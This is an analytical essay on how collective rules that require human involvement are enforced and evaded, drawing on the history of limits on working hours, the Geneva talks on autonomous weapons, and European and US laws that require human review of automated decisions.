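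The Ten Hours Act followed in 1847. Its sponsor, John Fielden, was one of the country's largest cotton manufacturers. The act covered women and teenagers but not men. Men still campaigned for it because they expected mills to stop when the women and teenagers went home. Some owners instead kept their mills open well beyond ten hours by bringing women and teenagers in and out in staggered shifts, so that none of them exceeded the limit on paper. An inspector quoted in the encyclopedia article *Factory Acts* noted that the lit windows showed how long a mill was running but not how long each person worked, and inspectors had almost no other way to check.

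Parliament dealt with this in 1850 by giving women and teenagers a fixed working day, normally from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. with an hour and a half for meals. This raised the legal limit from 58 hours a week to 60, but an inspector could now check compliance by standing outside the factory gate.

Some employers asked for regulation using almost exactly the argument for a collective mandate. Marx (1867), in *Capital*, quotes an 1863 petition from 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons. The firms deplored the hours that children worked in their own potteries, said that no agreement between manufacturers could end the practice, and asked for a law. Signing a petition takes little effort, but these firms were asking for a limit on themselves. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries in 1864.

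Opponents had predicted that the limits would be ruinous. Lord Althorp warned in 1833 that the original bill might strengthen foreign competitors. *The Industrial Revolution* considers that danger real, because the United States and France together already produced two-thirds as much cotton cloth and yarn as Britain. In 1837 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior calculated that a typical mill made its whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so shortening the day by an hour would eliminate the profit. He had overlooked that a mill that closes an hour earlier also uses less cotton. As Martin notes, the inspectors did not ruin the British economy. Senior had greatly overestimated the absolute cost of the rule, as an industry can easily do when it dislikes a rule.

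Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over their water-powered rivals. Steam mills could run the same hours every day, but water mills stopped when the river was low and made up the time with very long days afterwards, which the Act restricted. He argued that steam-mill owners gained because the Act raised their competitors' costs by more than their own.

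Water mills were already dying out, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the Act. They also treated children worst, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, so a rule aimed purely at protecting children would also have burdened those mills most. Still, Marvel's finding makes an owner's support for a rule weaker evidence of that owner's values. An insurer that already employs hundreds of doctors could welcome a law requiring doctors to review claims just because a new competitor would have to hire some.

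### The European opt-out

The European Union's Working Time Directive, which dates from 1993, limits the working week to an average of 48 hours including overtime, normally measured over up to four months. A member state may let individual workers agree to exceed the limit, but the employer may not penalise anyone who refuses and must keep a record of those who agree.

This arrangement respects people who want to work more, a freedom the US Supreme Court upheld in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). In a rat race, though, it can bring the penalty back. Partners who used to judge an associate's willingness to work long hours by how late she stayed can now judge it by whether she signs. If she declines, the ban on retaliation may protect her from dismissal, but she would struggle to prove that her refusal was the reason someone else got the partnership.

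Britain, then an EU member, made the widest use of the opt-out. In its 2003 review, the European Commission cited an employers' survey in which about a third of British workers had signed, although only about 16% of the workforce worked more than 48 hours. So at least half of those who signed were giving up a protection they didn't currently need. The Commission also noted that employers often presented the form to new recruits along with the contract, when few people would want to seem difficult. Long working weeks became somewhat less common in Britain after the limit took effect in 1998, so the opt-out didn't make the limit worthless. But the signatures are weak evidence of how many people freely chose longer hours.

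The opt-out also spread. In 2000 Britain was the only state making general use of it. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled that time doctors spend on call at the hospital counts as work, even when they are asleep. This made the limit much more expensive for hospitals. By 2010 sixteen states allowed the opt-out, eleven of them only in jobs with a lot of on-call time.

A rule requiring human review of insurance claims could fail in the same way if it let patients waive the review. Insurers would print the waiver in every new policy, perhaps with a small discount, and most customers would sign it long before they had a claim to dispute. An insurer that didn't offer the discount would again be at a disadvantage.

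### Truck drivers' logs

US rules have limited truck drivers' hours since the 1930s. For most of that time drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, and according to *'Data Driven' Review*, drivers, employers and customers evaded the limits when money was at stake. From December 2017 the government required an electronic device, connected to the engine, that records when the truck is moving. The limits and the practice of suspending them in emergencies stayed the same, so the change is close to a pure test of better enforcement.

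Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the federal mandate for truck monitoring devices using data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, many of the largest trucking companies had installed the devices years before the mandate. The researchers used eight of these companies as a control group for smaller firms that had probably waited until the devices were required.

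Firms with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations after the electronic logging requirement began. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% at first and by more than 50% once strict enforcement started in April 2018.

The devices did not record how drivers behaved within their legal hours. Unsafe driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% among single-truck firms. Drivers who earn more by covering more miles had fewer hours to drive. Scott told FreightWaves, for *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, that they "have had to try to work faster".

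Before the change, the Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes instead rose by an estimated 11.6% for the smallest operators and 9% for firms with two to twenty trucks. The study behind these estimates covers only about the first nine months, when drivers were still adjusting, and the researchers conclude only that crashes did not decrease and may have increased.

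The devices may still have worked as a way to remove a competitive penalty. A large company that had kept to the legal hours no longer lost as many loads to small rivals that falsified their logbooks. But the public had accepted the burden of the rule for the sake of safer roads, and these data show no sign that the roads became safer.

### Doctors in training

American hospitals depend on residents, who are qualified doctors in several years of specialist training. In July 2003 the body that accredits their programmes limited them to 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks, and to 30 hours in a row. Landrigan and colleagues (2006), in *Interns' Compliance With Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work-Hour Limits*, collected confidential monthly reports from first-year residents across the country before and after the change. In the first year of the limits, 83.6% reported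 violations in at least one month. About two-thirds had worked more than 30 hours in a row, and 43% had exceeded the weekly limit. Average hours fell by only 5.8%, from 70.7 to 66.6 a week.

The accrediting body itself found far fewer violations. Its main sanction was to withdraw a programme's accreditation, which would have damaged the careers of the residents the rule was supposed to protect, so they had good reason not to complain. Hours are easy to count, but enforcing a limit on them also depends on whether the people counting are willing to report them.

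In 2011 the accrediting body cut first-year residents' shifts to 16 hours. Two large randomised trials then tested looser rules, which kept the 80-hour week but dropped the limits on individual shifts. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria et al., 2016) compared 117 surgical programmes. Under the looser rules, 9.1% of patients died or had serious complications, compared with 9.0% under the standard rules. Silber and colleagues (2019) found similarly little difference in deaths across 63 internal medicine programmes. In 2017, after the first trial, the accrediting body again allowed first-year residents to work 24-hour shifts, plus up to four more hours for handing over patients.

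A later trial by Landrigan and colleagues (2020) in six children's intensive care units found that residents made serious errors more often on shorter shifts (97 per thousand patient-days, compared with 79 on longer ones). Residents on the shorter shifts also cared for more patients each, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for that. Like the truck drivers' customers, the hospitals had not reduced the work to match the shorter hours.

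In the surgical trial, residents under the looser rules were more likely to say that their schedules harmed their time with family and friends. The shift limits may therefore still be worthwhile as a way to give young doctors a life outside the hospital, and the finding that patients fared equally well under either rule is reassuring for that purpose. But the same finding removes most of the case for the limits as a way to protect patients. A mandate for human decisions could face the same kind of trial, and its survival would depend on whether its supporters wanted to help the people making the decisions or the people affected by them.

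### From hours to judgement

The history of working hours supports the premise that competitors can want a limit that none of them will adopt alone. The associates' answers and the potters' petition are direct evidence of this. The history also suggests that inspection matters more than the wording of the law, since Peel's Act of 1802 and the paper logbooks had little effect until someone could check compliance.

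Limits on working hours became easier to keep as machinery improved. Workers produced more in each hour and could afford to work fewer hours, so legal limits tended to tighten. Tired people also get less done, so less output is lost by sending them home. Better AI makes a rule that requires human decisions harder to keep, because obeying it means giving up more in absolute terms.

The larger difference is that an inspector can measure time but not attention. A regulator could require a doctor to keep a patient's file open for ten minutes before refusing a claim, and software could log those minutes as reliably as a device in a truck logs driving time, but the doctor might not read the file. Rebitzer and Taylor set out a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom that fits this case. A job needs two kinds of effort, output is one multiplied by the other, and the employer can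 measure only one of them. If the employer pays a bonus for the measured kind, the worker puts all their effort into it and output is zero. If the employer pays a flat wage and asks for both kinds, a worker who likes to be moderately busy may provide both, and output is a quarter of what it could be if the employer could measure both.

Similarly, ten logged minutes would not help a patient if the doctor ignored the file. But a legal minimum differs somewhat from a bonus, because a doctor who has to spend ten minutes on a file gains no time by ignoring it and might as well read it. That holds only while the doctor has nothing else to do. An insurer that wanted more work from the doctor could let the doctor keep six files open at once, and the log would show ten minutes for each.

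## Required human control over weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing human control of weapons since 2014, and they still disagree about what a person would have to do to comply with a rule requiring it. Limits on mill hours were easier to check, because an inspector could see whether a mill had closed on time.

Many proposals to require human control over weapons started from the phrase "meaningful human control". It came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In 2013 the group argued that people should have such control over every individual attack. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes reasoned that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that someone who presses a button whenever a computer signals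 a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't control the weapon.

In practice, human control over a weapon requires four conditions. An operator who attacks a truck has to know what the truck is and who is near it, have time to judge whether the attack is lawful, be able to call it off, and answer for the result. An officer who approved each target as fast as Cigna's doctors refused insurance claims would not meet this standard.

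Human Rights Watch (2018) gave several reasons for requiring human control over weapons. Nobody can program a machine in advance for every situation it may face. Someone has to judge in each case whether force is necessary and proportionate. It would also be legally difficult, and often unfair, to hold a person responsible for something a robot did that nobody could have foreseen.

The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva talks, argued that the technology can help armed forces comply with the laws of war. If autonomous weapons turn out to hit fewer civilians than human soldiers do, the argument that humans have better judgement will weaken, but the argument that someone must be responsible for mistakes will still apply, because even a very accurate weapon sometimes hits the wrong target.

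### Speed and jamming

The penalty for keeping people in control of weapons is mostly military and only in small part financial. People take time to judge, which slows an attack, and they usually need a radio link to call it off, which the enemy can jam.

In Ukraine, both armies jam the signals between small drones and their operators. Some drones therefore carry software that keeps them on course for a target after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. On those figures, an army that required a live radio link until impact would need at least 3.5 times as many drones for the same number of hits. Both sides also steer drones through long fibre-optic cables, which jamming doesn't affect. The cable keeps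 a person in control until impact, but it adds weight and limits range. Better engineering can therefore either increase or reduce the competitive penalty for keeping human control.

A rule that bound both armies would remove much of the remaining competitive penalty for keeping human control. If both armies needed an officer to confirm every attack they made, both would be slower and neither would gain much. But an incoming missile arrives just as quickly whether or not a person chose to launch it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the last session of the expert talks, Singapore's delegate pointed out that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. This disadvantage does not depend on how the enemy makes decisions, so restricting the enemy's decision-making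 would not remove it.

At a summit on military AI in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. They wanted responsible restrictions but didn't want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a pledge at the summit. More than 60, including the United States, had signed the document from the previous summit, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an article from the Canadian think tank CIGI.

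The two-firm game understates the difficulty in two ways. A firm that loses customers can usually recover, but a state that loses a war may not survive, so the relative loss is far larger. The game also assumes equal rivals. If one state has better AI and gains 3 at the other's expense when both delegate, it will refuse a rule that gives it only 2, even though the weaker state would go from −3 to 2. According to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the United States, Russia and other states that already have the technology are reluctant to accept binding limits.

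### Meaningful or context-appropriate

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. By the end of 2025, their working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It defined a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening.

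In the draft, control over such a weapon came mainly from limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, along with a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Control can't mean that a person approves each target. A commander who lets a weapon attack any tank within a certain area for two hours has set a policy, much like the staff who decided which tests Cigna would pay for, and the weapon then makes the individual decisions.

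For campaigners, the advantage of "meaningful" is that it implies a minimum level of control, even when an army would find less more convenient. "Context-appropriate" lets armed forces exercise less control where they think less is enough, for instance on a warship that shoots down missiles far from any civilians. Since 2012, a US Defense Department directive has similarly called for "appropriate levels" of human judgement.

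Relying on context is risky because states rarely confine weapons to the context that justified them. Human Rights Watch (2025) recalled that defenders of cluster munitions often said the weapons would be safe to use against tanks in a desert. Once states had the munitions, they used them repeatedly in cities and towns.

Even so, Human Rights Watch (2026) was more concerned with the term's legal effect than with the term itself. The draft stated that human control was necessary but didn't clearly prohibit weapons without it.

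At the final session, in late August and early September 2026, delegates argued about the order of the words in "human judgement and control". Israel objected that the phrase could suggest continuous human control of a weapon while it operates. It thought people could also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, plan its mission and decide to activate it. The chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead, and Britain agreed, saying that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls an armed force needs. The chair's wording prevailed, although Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could be taken to mean that a machine controls itself.

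The chair's draft let people control a weapon indirectly, provided they determined that its expected effects would be lawful. Pakistan warned that a state could satisfy this rule by making the determination in good faith before an attack, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on a new judgement if circumstances changed.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) offered a more workable test. In its view, the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. This test would probably allow an automatic gun that fires only at incoming missiles over the sea, but rule out a drone that searches a town for fighters, because nobody could foresee whom the drone would strike.

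### What states agreed in 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in early September. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair summarised the report as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Italy's delegate added that people can exercise both "directly or indirectly".

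Late changes removed much of the text's detail. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, or whether weapons are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. France's delegate said it also lacks limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two countries also removed a requirement that people review AI-identified targets before an attack.

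That last deletion may matter more than the order of the words. Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target an AI system had suggested in Gaza before approving a strike. The army said its analysts examined targets independently. Because a person approved each strike, the system was not an autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition. A rule on reviewing AI's suggestions could have covered this practice, but it would also have needed to specify how careful the review must be.

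After the report's adoption, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that there was no convincing case for new preventive restrictions. He called human control important for compliance but said states should choose its forms and methods themselves. A collective mandate on those terms would let each state decide what human control required, so states would have little assurance that their rivals were keeping it.

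The United States praised the new paragraphs on control and human judgement. It wanted states to work further on how existing law applies and to share their current practices voluntarily. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that both countries oppose new binding instruments because they consider existing law sufficient. The United States also voted against a 2025 United Nations resolution on military AI because it saw the resolution as a step towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

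The ICRC wants binding rules on autonomous weapons but not a ban on all of them. Its paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes to prohibit those that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the targets, area, duration and scale of the rest. The main reason it gives is that users of these weapons probably won't know who or what will be struck, or when and where. It also expects the weapons to spread, including to armed groups. Campaigners broadly support the same rules but put more emphasis on dignity. They argue that a machine should never select a person to kill, however accurate it is.

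Most states in the convention now support negotiating a binding instrument. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported this by September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In November, halfway through the conference that would decide what came next, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

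However, the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last hours of the conference from the viewpoint of a treaty supporter. The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, the proposal's supporters accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. At about 3.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text no longer contained either.

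States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without deciding whether it will be legally binding. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation.

Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without Russia or the United States, a possibility that Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the expert talks, raised in March. Such a treaty might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but the states that joined would still face rivals that had not. Le Poidevin notes that European countries have recently left the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats. A rule that covers only some competitors can lose members when they expect to need the weapon.

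### How to check for a human decision

A drone that waits for its operator to confirm a target can look identical to one that doesn't. The difference may be a software setting, which the owner can change after an inspector leaves. The wreckage of a target also doesn't show whether anybody approved the attack.

The September report partly addresses this problem by defining autonomous weapons based on what they can do. Before it was adopted, the chair said that a system's purpose and primary function don't matter, according to a United Nations transcript. A drone with an automatic mode would therefore count even if its owner promised never to use that mode. But inspectors would probably have to examine the software to find such a mode, and Turkey stated for the record at the same meeting that the report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code.

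In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check that states were keeping weapons under human control. Each weapon would record what its operator saw and did. The state would keep the recording secret but give an international body a short code computed from it, so that any later edit could be detected. If another state questioned an attack, the weapon's owner would hand over the recording, and the body would check it against the code.

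This could expose a recording altered after the event, but not one that was false from the start. A genuine recording would show that an officer had pressed a button, but not that the officer had thought about the target. States would also have to hand over evidence of possible war crimes, which they rarely do willingly. The December 2025 draft asked for much less, leaving each state to investigate its own incidents.

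Limits on area, duration and number of attacks look more promising. They resemble the fixed working day of 1850, which let inspectors check a mill from outside the gate. If a treaty allowed a weapon to operate only within a declared area, a strike 50 kilometres outside it would be evidence of a violation. A treaty could also limit the number of attacks before someone has to authorise more, which Norway called "a very practical way" to keep results in line with a commander's intentions. The chair's revised text had dropped the explicit mention of the number of attacks, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

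### Blinding lasers

The ICRC's preferred precedent is the 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. States agreed to it before such weapons were in wide use. Armies have not adopted blinding lasers as a standard weapon even though the protocol has no inspection system, which shows that states can jointly refrain from adopting a weapon without much verification.

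They gave up very little, though. The ban allows lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable the enemy's sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. An army has many other ways to stop enemy soldiers, so the ban barely weakens it and gives it little reason to cheat. Systematic use of blinding lasers would also leave recognisable injuries, which doctors could report.

Autonomous weapons have none of these advantages. Armies have begun to use them, and they are valuable when the enemy is jamming precisely because they can act without a person. The injuries they cause look like those from any other weapon. The closest parallel to the laser ban would be a narrow prohibition on weapons that hunt people, with looser rules for those that attack missiles and vehicles. Armies would give up less military advantage under such a rule, but inspectors would still have to find out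 what a weapon's software can recognise.

### Nuclear launch

The United States and China have agreed on human control in one case, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain that control at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

This was easier because neither country had much to gain from delegating the launch decision to a machine. Both have missiles on submarines or mobile launchers that are hard to find and destroy, so they can retaliate after an attack without a machine's reaction speed. A mistake could destroy both countries. Leaders also have a strong personal interest in keeping the decision, since a machine that could launch on its own would take away their greatest power.

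In the two-firm game, this is the case where human involvement is worth more than the whole penalty for keeping it, so competitors keep it without any rule. The statement may still be useful, because a government that trusts its rival to keep people in charge has less reason to fear an automatic attack. But it isn't binding and doesn't provide for inspections, so it is weak evidence about whether the same two countries could agree to give up a weapon they wanted.

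The penalty for keeping human control could also rise. A government that expects a first strike to kill its leaders may want retaliation to happen without them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this in the 1980s, although by most accounts it left the final launch to a few officers in a bunker. Russia was not part of the Lima statement, which also doesn't cover AI systems that might detect an attack and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act on such a warning would still make the decision, but might have little time to check whether the warning was true.

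## Required human review of automated decisions

In 1978 France barred companies and public bodies from judging a person's behaviour solely from a computer-generated profile. The European Union adopted a similar rule for all its members in 1995, and Britain and several US states now have their own versions. These laws protect the people affected by a decision, such as borrowers and employees, so the case for them doesn't depend on competition. But a law that makes every lender keep loan officers also spares each lender from competing with others that have none. How much it spares them depends on what the loan officers have to do, and whether they must do it before or after the decision takes effect.

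### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

The current European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A dismissal or a refused loan would normally qualify. A company may automate the whole decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

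Because of the word "solely", a company can avoid the article by adding a person to the process. European data protection regulators tried to limit this in 2018 guidance. Under that guidance, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said that staff on its risk team in Kraków had investigated the cases and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and concluded that their part was little more than symbolic. In a parallel case, the court ordered Ola, a rival taxi app, to explain the fraud scores and earnings profiles it compiled on drivers.

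Splitting a decision between two companies doesn't necessarily avoid Article 22 either. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use its scores to decide on loans. When a woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the agency didn't count as making the decision and the bank couldn't explain the score.

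Under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters how often people depart from a score, but that rate doesn't by itself show whether they reviewed the cases carefully. Loan officers who refuse 98 of every 100 low scorers may be signing without thinking, or they may have read every file and found that the score was right. As AI improves, careful reviewers should agree with it more often, so their decisions will be harder to distinguish from those of careless reviewers.

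The largest fine under Article 22, €824,990,000, was for a simpler case. The Dutch data protection authority imposed it on Uber in August 2026. The French regulator, which received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) that Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, with no human intervention. This happened between 2018 and 2022 (PPC Land, 2026). *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people are now involved. The drivers complained in 2020, so a competitor that had employed human reviewers all along would have paid for them for years before Uber was fined.

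In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22, partly by letting a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Under the current text, a lender would struggle to argue that automation is necessary while its rivals use loan officers. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the change would abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. By March 2026 a draft compromise between member states appeared to have dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

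### The AI Act's overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to the design of AI systems. Companies that make high-risk systems, including those for hiring, dismissing staff and scoring credit, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
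- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires companies that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches of either article can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties have been delayed and will apply to most of these systems from December 2027.

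Nearly all of Article 14 sets out what a person must be able to do, without requiring them to do it in each case. Having someone on the loop, who watches a system reject job applicants and can stop it, could therefore be enough. The exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although other laws can exempt police and border authorities.

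McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody has explained how companies should comply or who the overseer should be. McClune says some companies now rehire senior staff they had let go, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. The article gives no figures for this, but it suggests that human oversight could cost a company more than the old salaries if the company first dismisses the people who could do it.

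### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with provisions from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now fully automate significant decisions on almost any lawful basis. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A company that automates a decision must tell the person about it, let them comment, and provide human intervention if they ask. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

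These duties apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision results from profiling. Ministers can also decide by regulation whether particular arrangements count as meaningful, so without passing a new Act, a government could change how much human involvement a decision needs to fall outside these duties.

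These rules mainly let companies have people review decisions on request instead of making them all, which is much cheaper. Suppose a lender decides 100,000 applications a year. If a person spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 16,700 hours. If software decides, and 0.2% of applicants ask for a review that takes an hour, the reviews take 200 hours. The 0.2% is the share of refusals that US health insurance customers appealed, and borrowers who receive a clear notice might ask more often. But even at 5%, the reviews would take less than a third of the time needed for people to decide every application. A British lender that still has people decide every application now does so by choice, and again has to compete with lenders that don't.

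### Dismissals in California

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is stricter but covers fewer decisions. Its predecessor, SB 7, also required a human reviewer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he considered its restrictions and notice requirements too broad. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers, noted that SB 947 addressed some of his concerns. Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027.

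The enacted text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. An employer that relies *primarily* on the system must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employee must also receive a notice that the decision was based primarily on software and that a human corroborated it.

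Each violation carries a $500 penalty, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) adds that the state's labour commissioner can seek remedies such as reinstatement. If an employer is shown to have used such a system for the decision, it has to prove that it followed the law or didn't rely primarily on the software. Without this burden of proof, employers would have an easy excuse, because the law doesn't define "primarily".

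Legislators weakened the bill considerably in its last months. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's June analysis, *SB 947* (2026), describes a version that required the reviewer to investigate independently, covered independent contractors, and let workers sue. A coalition of business groups objected that any misstep would lead to costly litigation for even the smallest employers. None of the three provisions survived. Under this law, a delivery company that manages contractors through an app therefore need not have anyone review a decision to cut off their access, which gives it an advantage over a rival with employees.

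Dropping the independent investigation could matter even more. The committee's analysis mentions a software developer in California whose employer's system dismissed him because of an error in its data. He lost three weeks of work and pay before the company resolved the matter. Under the final law, a reviewer may corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. A reviewer who did only that might well have confirmed the mistake, while one who had to investigate independently would probably have called the developer's manager.

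### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, covers more kinds of decision, including those about jobs, housing, loans and education. It applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law covers decisions made from January 2027.

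The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November. Staney (2026) quotes the main provision in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters. If software scores, ranks or makes a recommendation about a person and the employer reviews the output before or during the decision, the rules presume the output influenced the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence that the decision-maker independently examined substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise. Earlier decisions that went against the software also count in the employer's favour.

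In one example in the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager simply hires the person at the top of a ranked list.

An employer that fails to rebut the presumption hasn't necessarily broken the law, but it must explain the software's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days and offer a human review on request. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have the authority to overturn the decision. According to Staney, the employer has 45 days to finish the review and may not use AI to assist in it.

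This gives employers two ways to comply. They can have people judge every case properly and keep evidence of it, so that the law no longer covers the decision. Or they can rely mainly on software and have people review a decision only when someone asks. The extra paperwork for the second option works a little like the tax on delegation in the two-firm game, though the amount depends on how many people ask for a review. The statute also requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If regulators judged what is reasonable against the price of an automated decision, the duty would weaken as AI became cheaper.

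California's privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day, are easier to avoid. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover a system only if the business uses its output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations contain no similar presumption that a score influenced whoever saw it.

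Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked Colorado to narrow the presumption and give companies at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Each violation can cost up to $20,000 under Colorado's consumer protection law, but only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation first. Staney reports that a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

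### One dismissal under three laws

Suppose a parcel company's software gives a low score for late deliveries to a driver the company employs, and recommends dismissal. A manager sees the score and agrees. Whether this counts as a human decision depends on what the manager did and where the driver works.

| What the manager does | GDPR Article 22 | California's SB 947 | Colorado's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
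| Confirms in seconds and reads nothing else | Automated | Not corroborated, so unlawful | Influenced by software |
| Checks the delivery log that the software used | Unclear | Corroborated by a human | Presumed influenced; rebuttal uncertain |
| Reads the log and personnel file and hears the driver's side | Human | Human, and perhaps not "primarily" based on software | Presumed influenced; rebuttal likely to succeed |

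The laws differ most in the middle row. The deliveries might have been late because the company's van kept breaking down, which the log doesn't record. The log confirms that they were late, so the manager has corroborated the output, which probably meets California's requirement. European regulators expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and a court might find that a manager who never asked about the van had not done so. In Colorado, the company could argue that the log is separate from the score, but it would have to show that the log was substantial information and that the manager analysed it independently.

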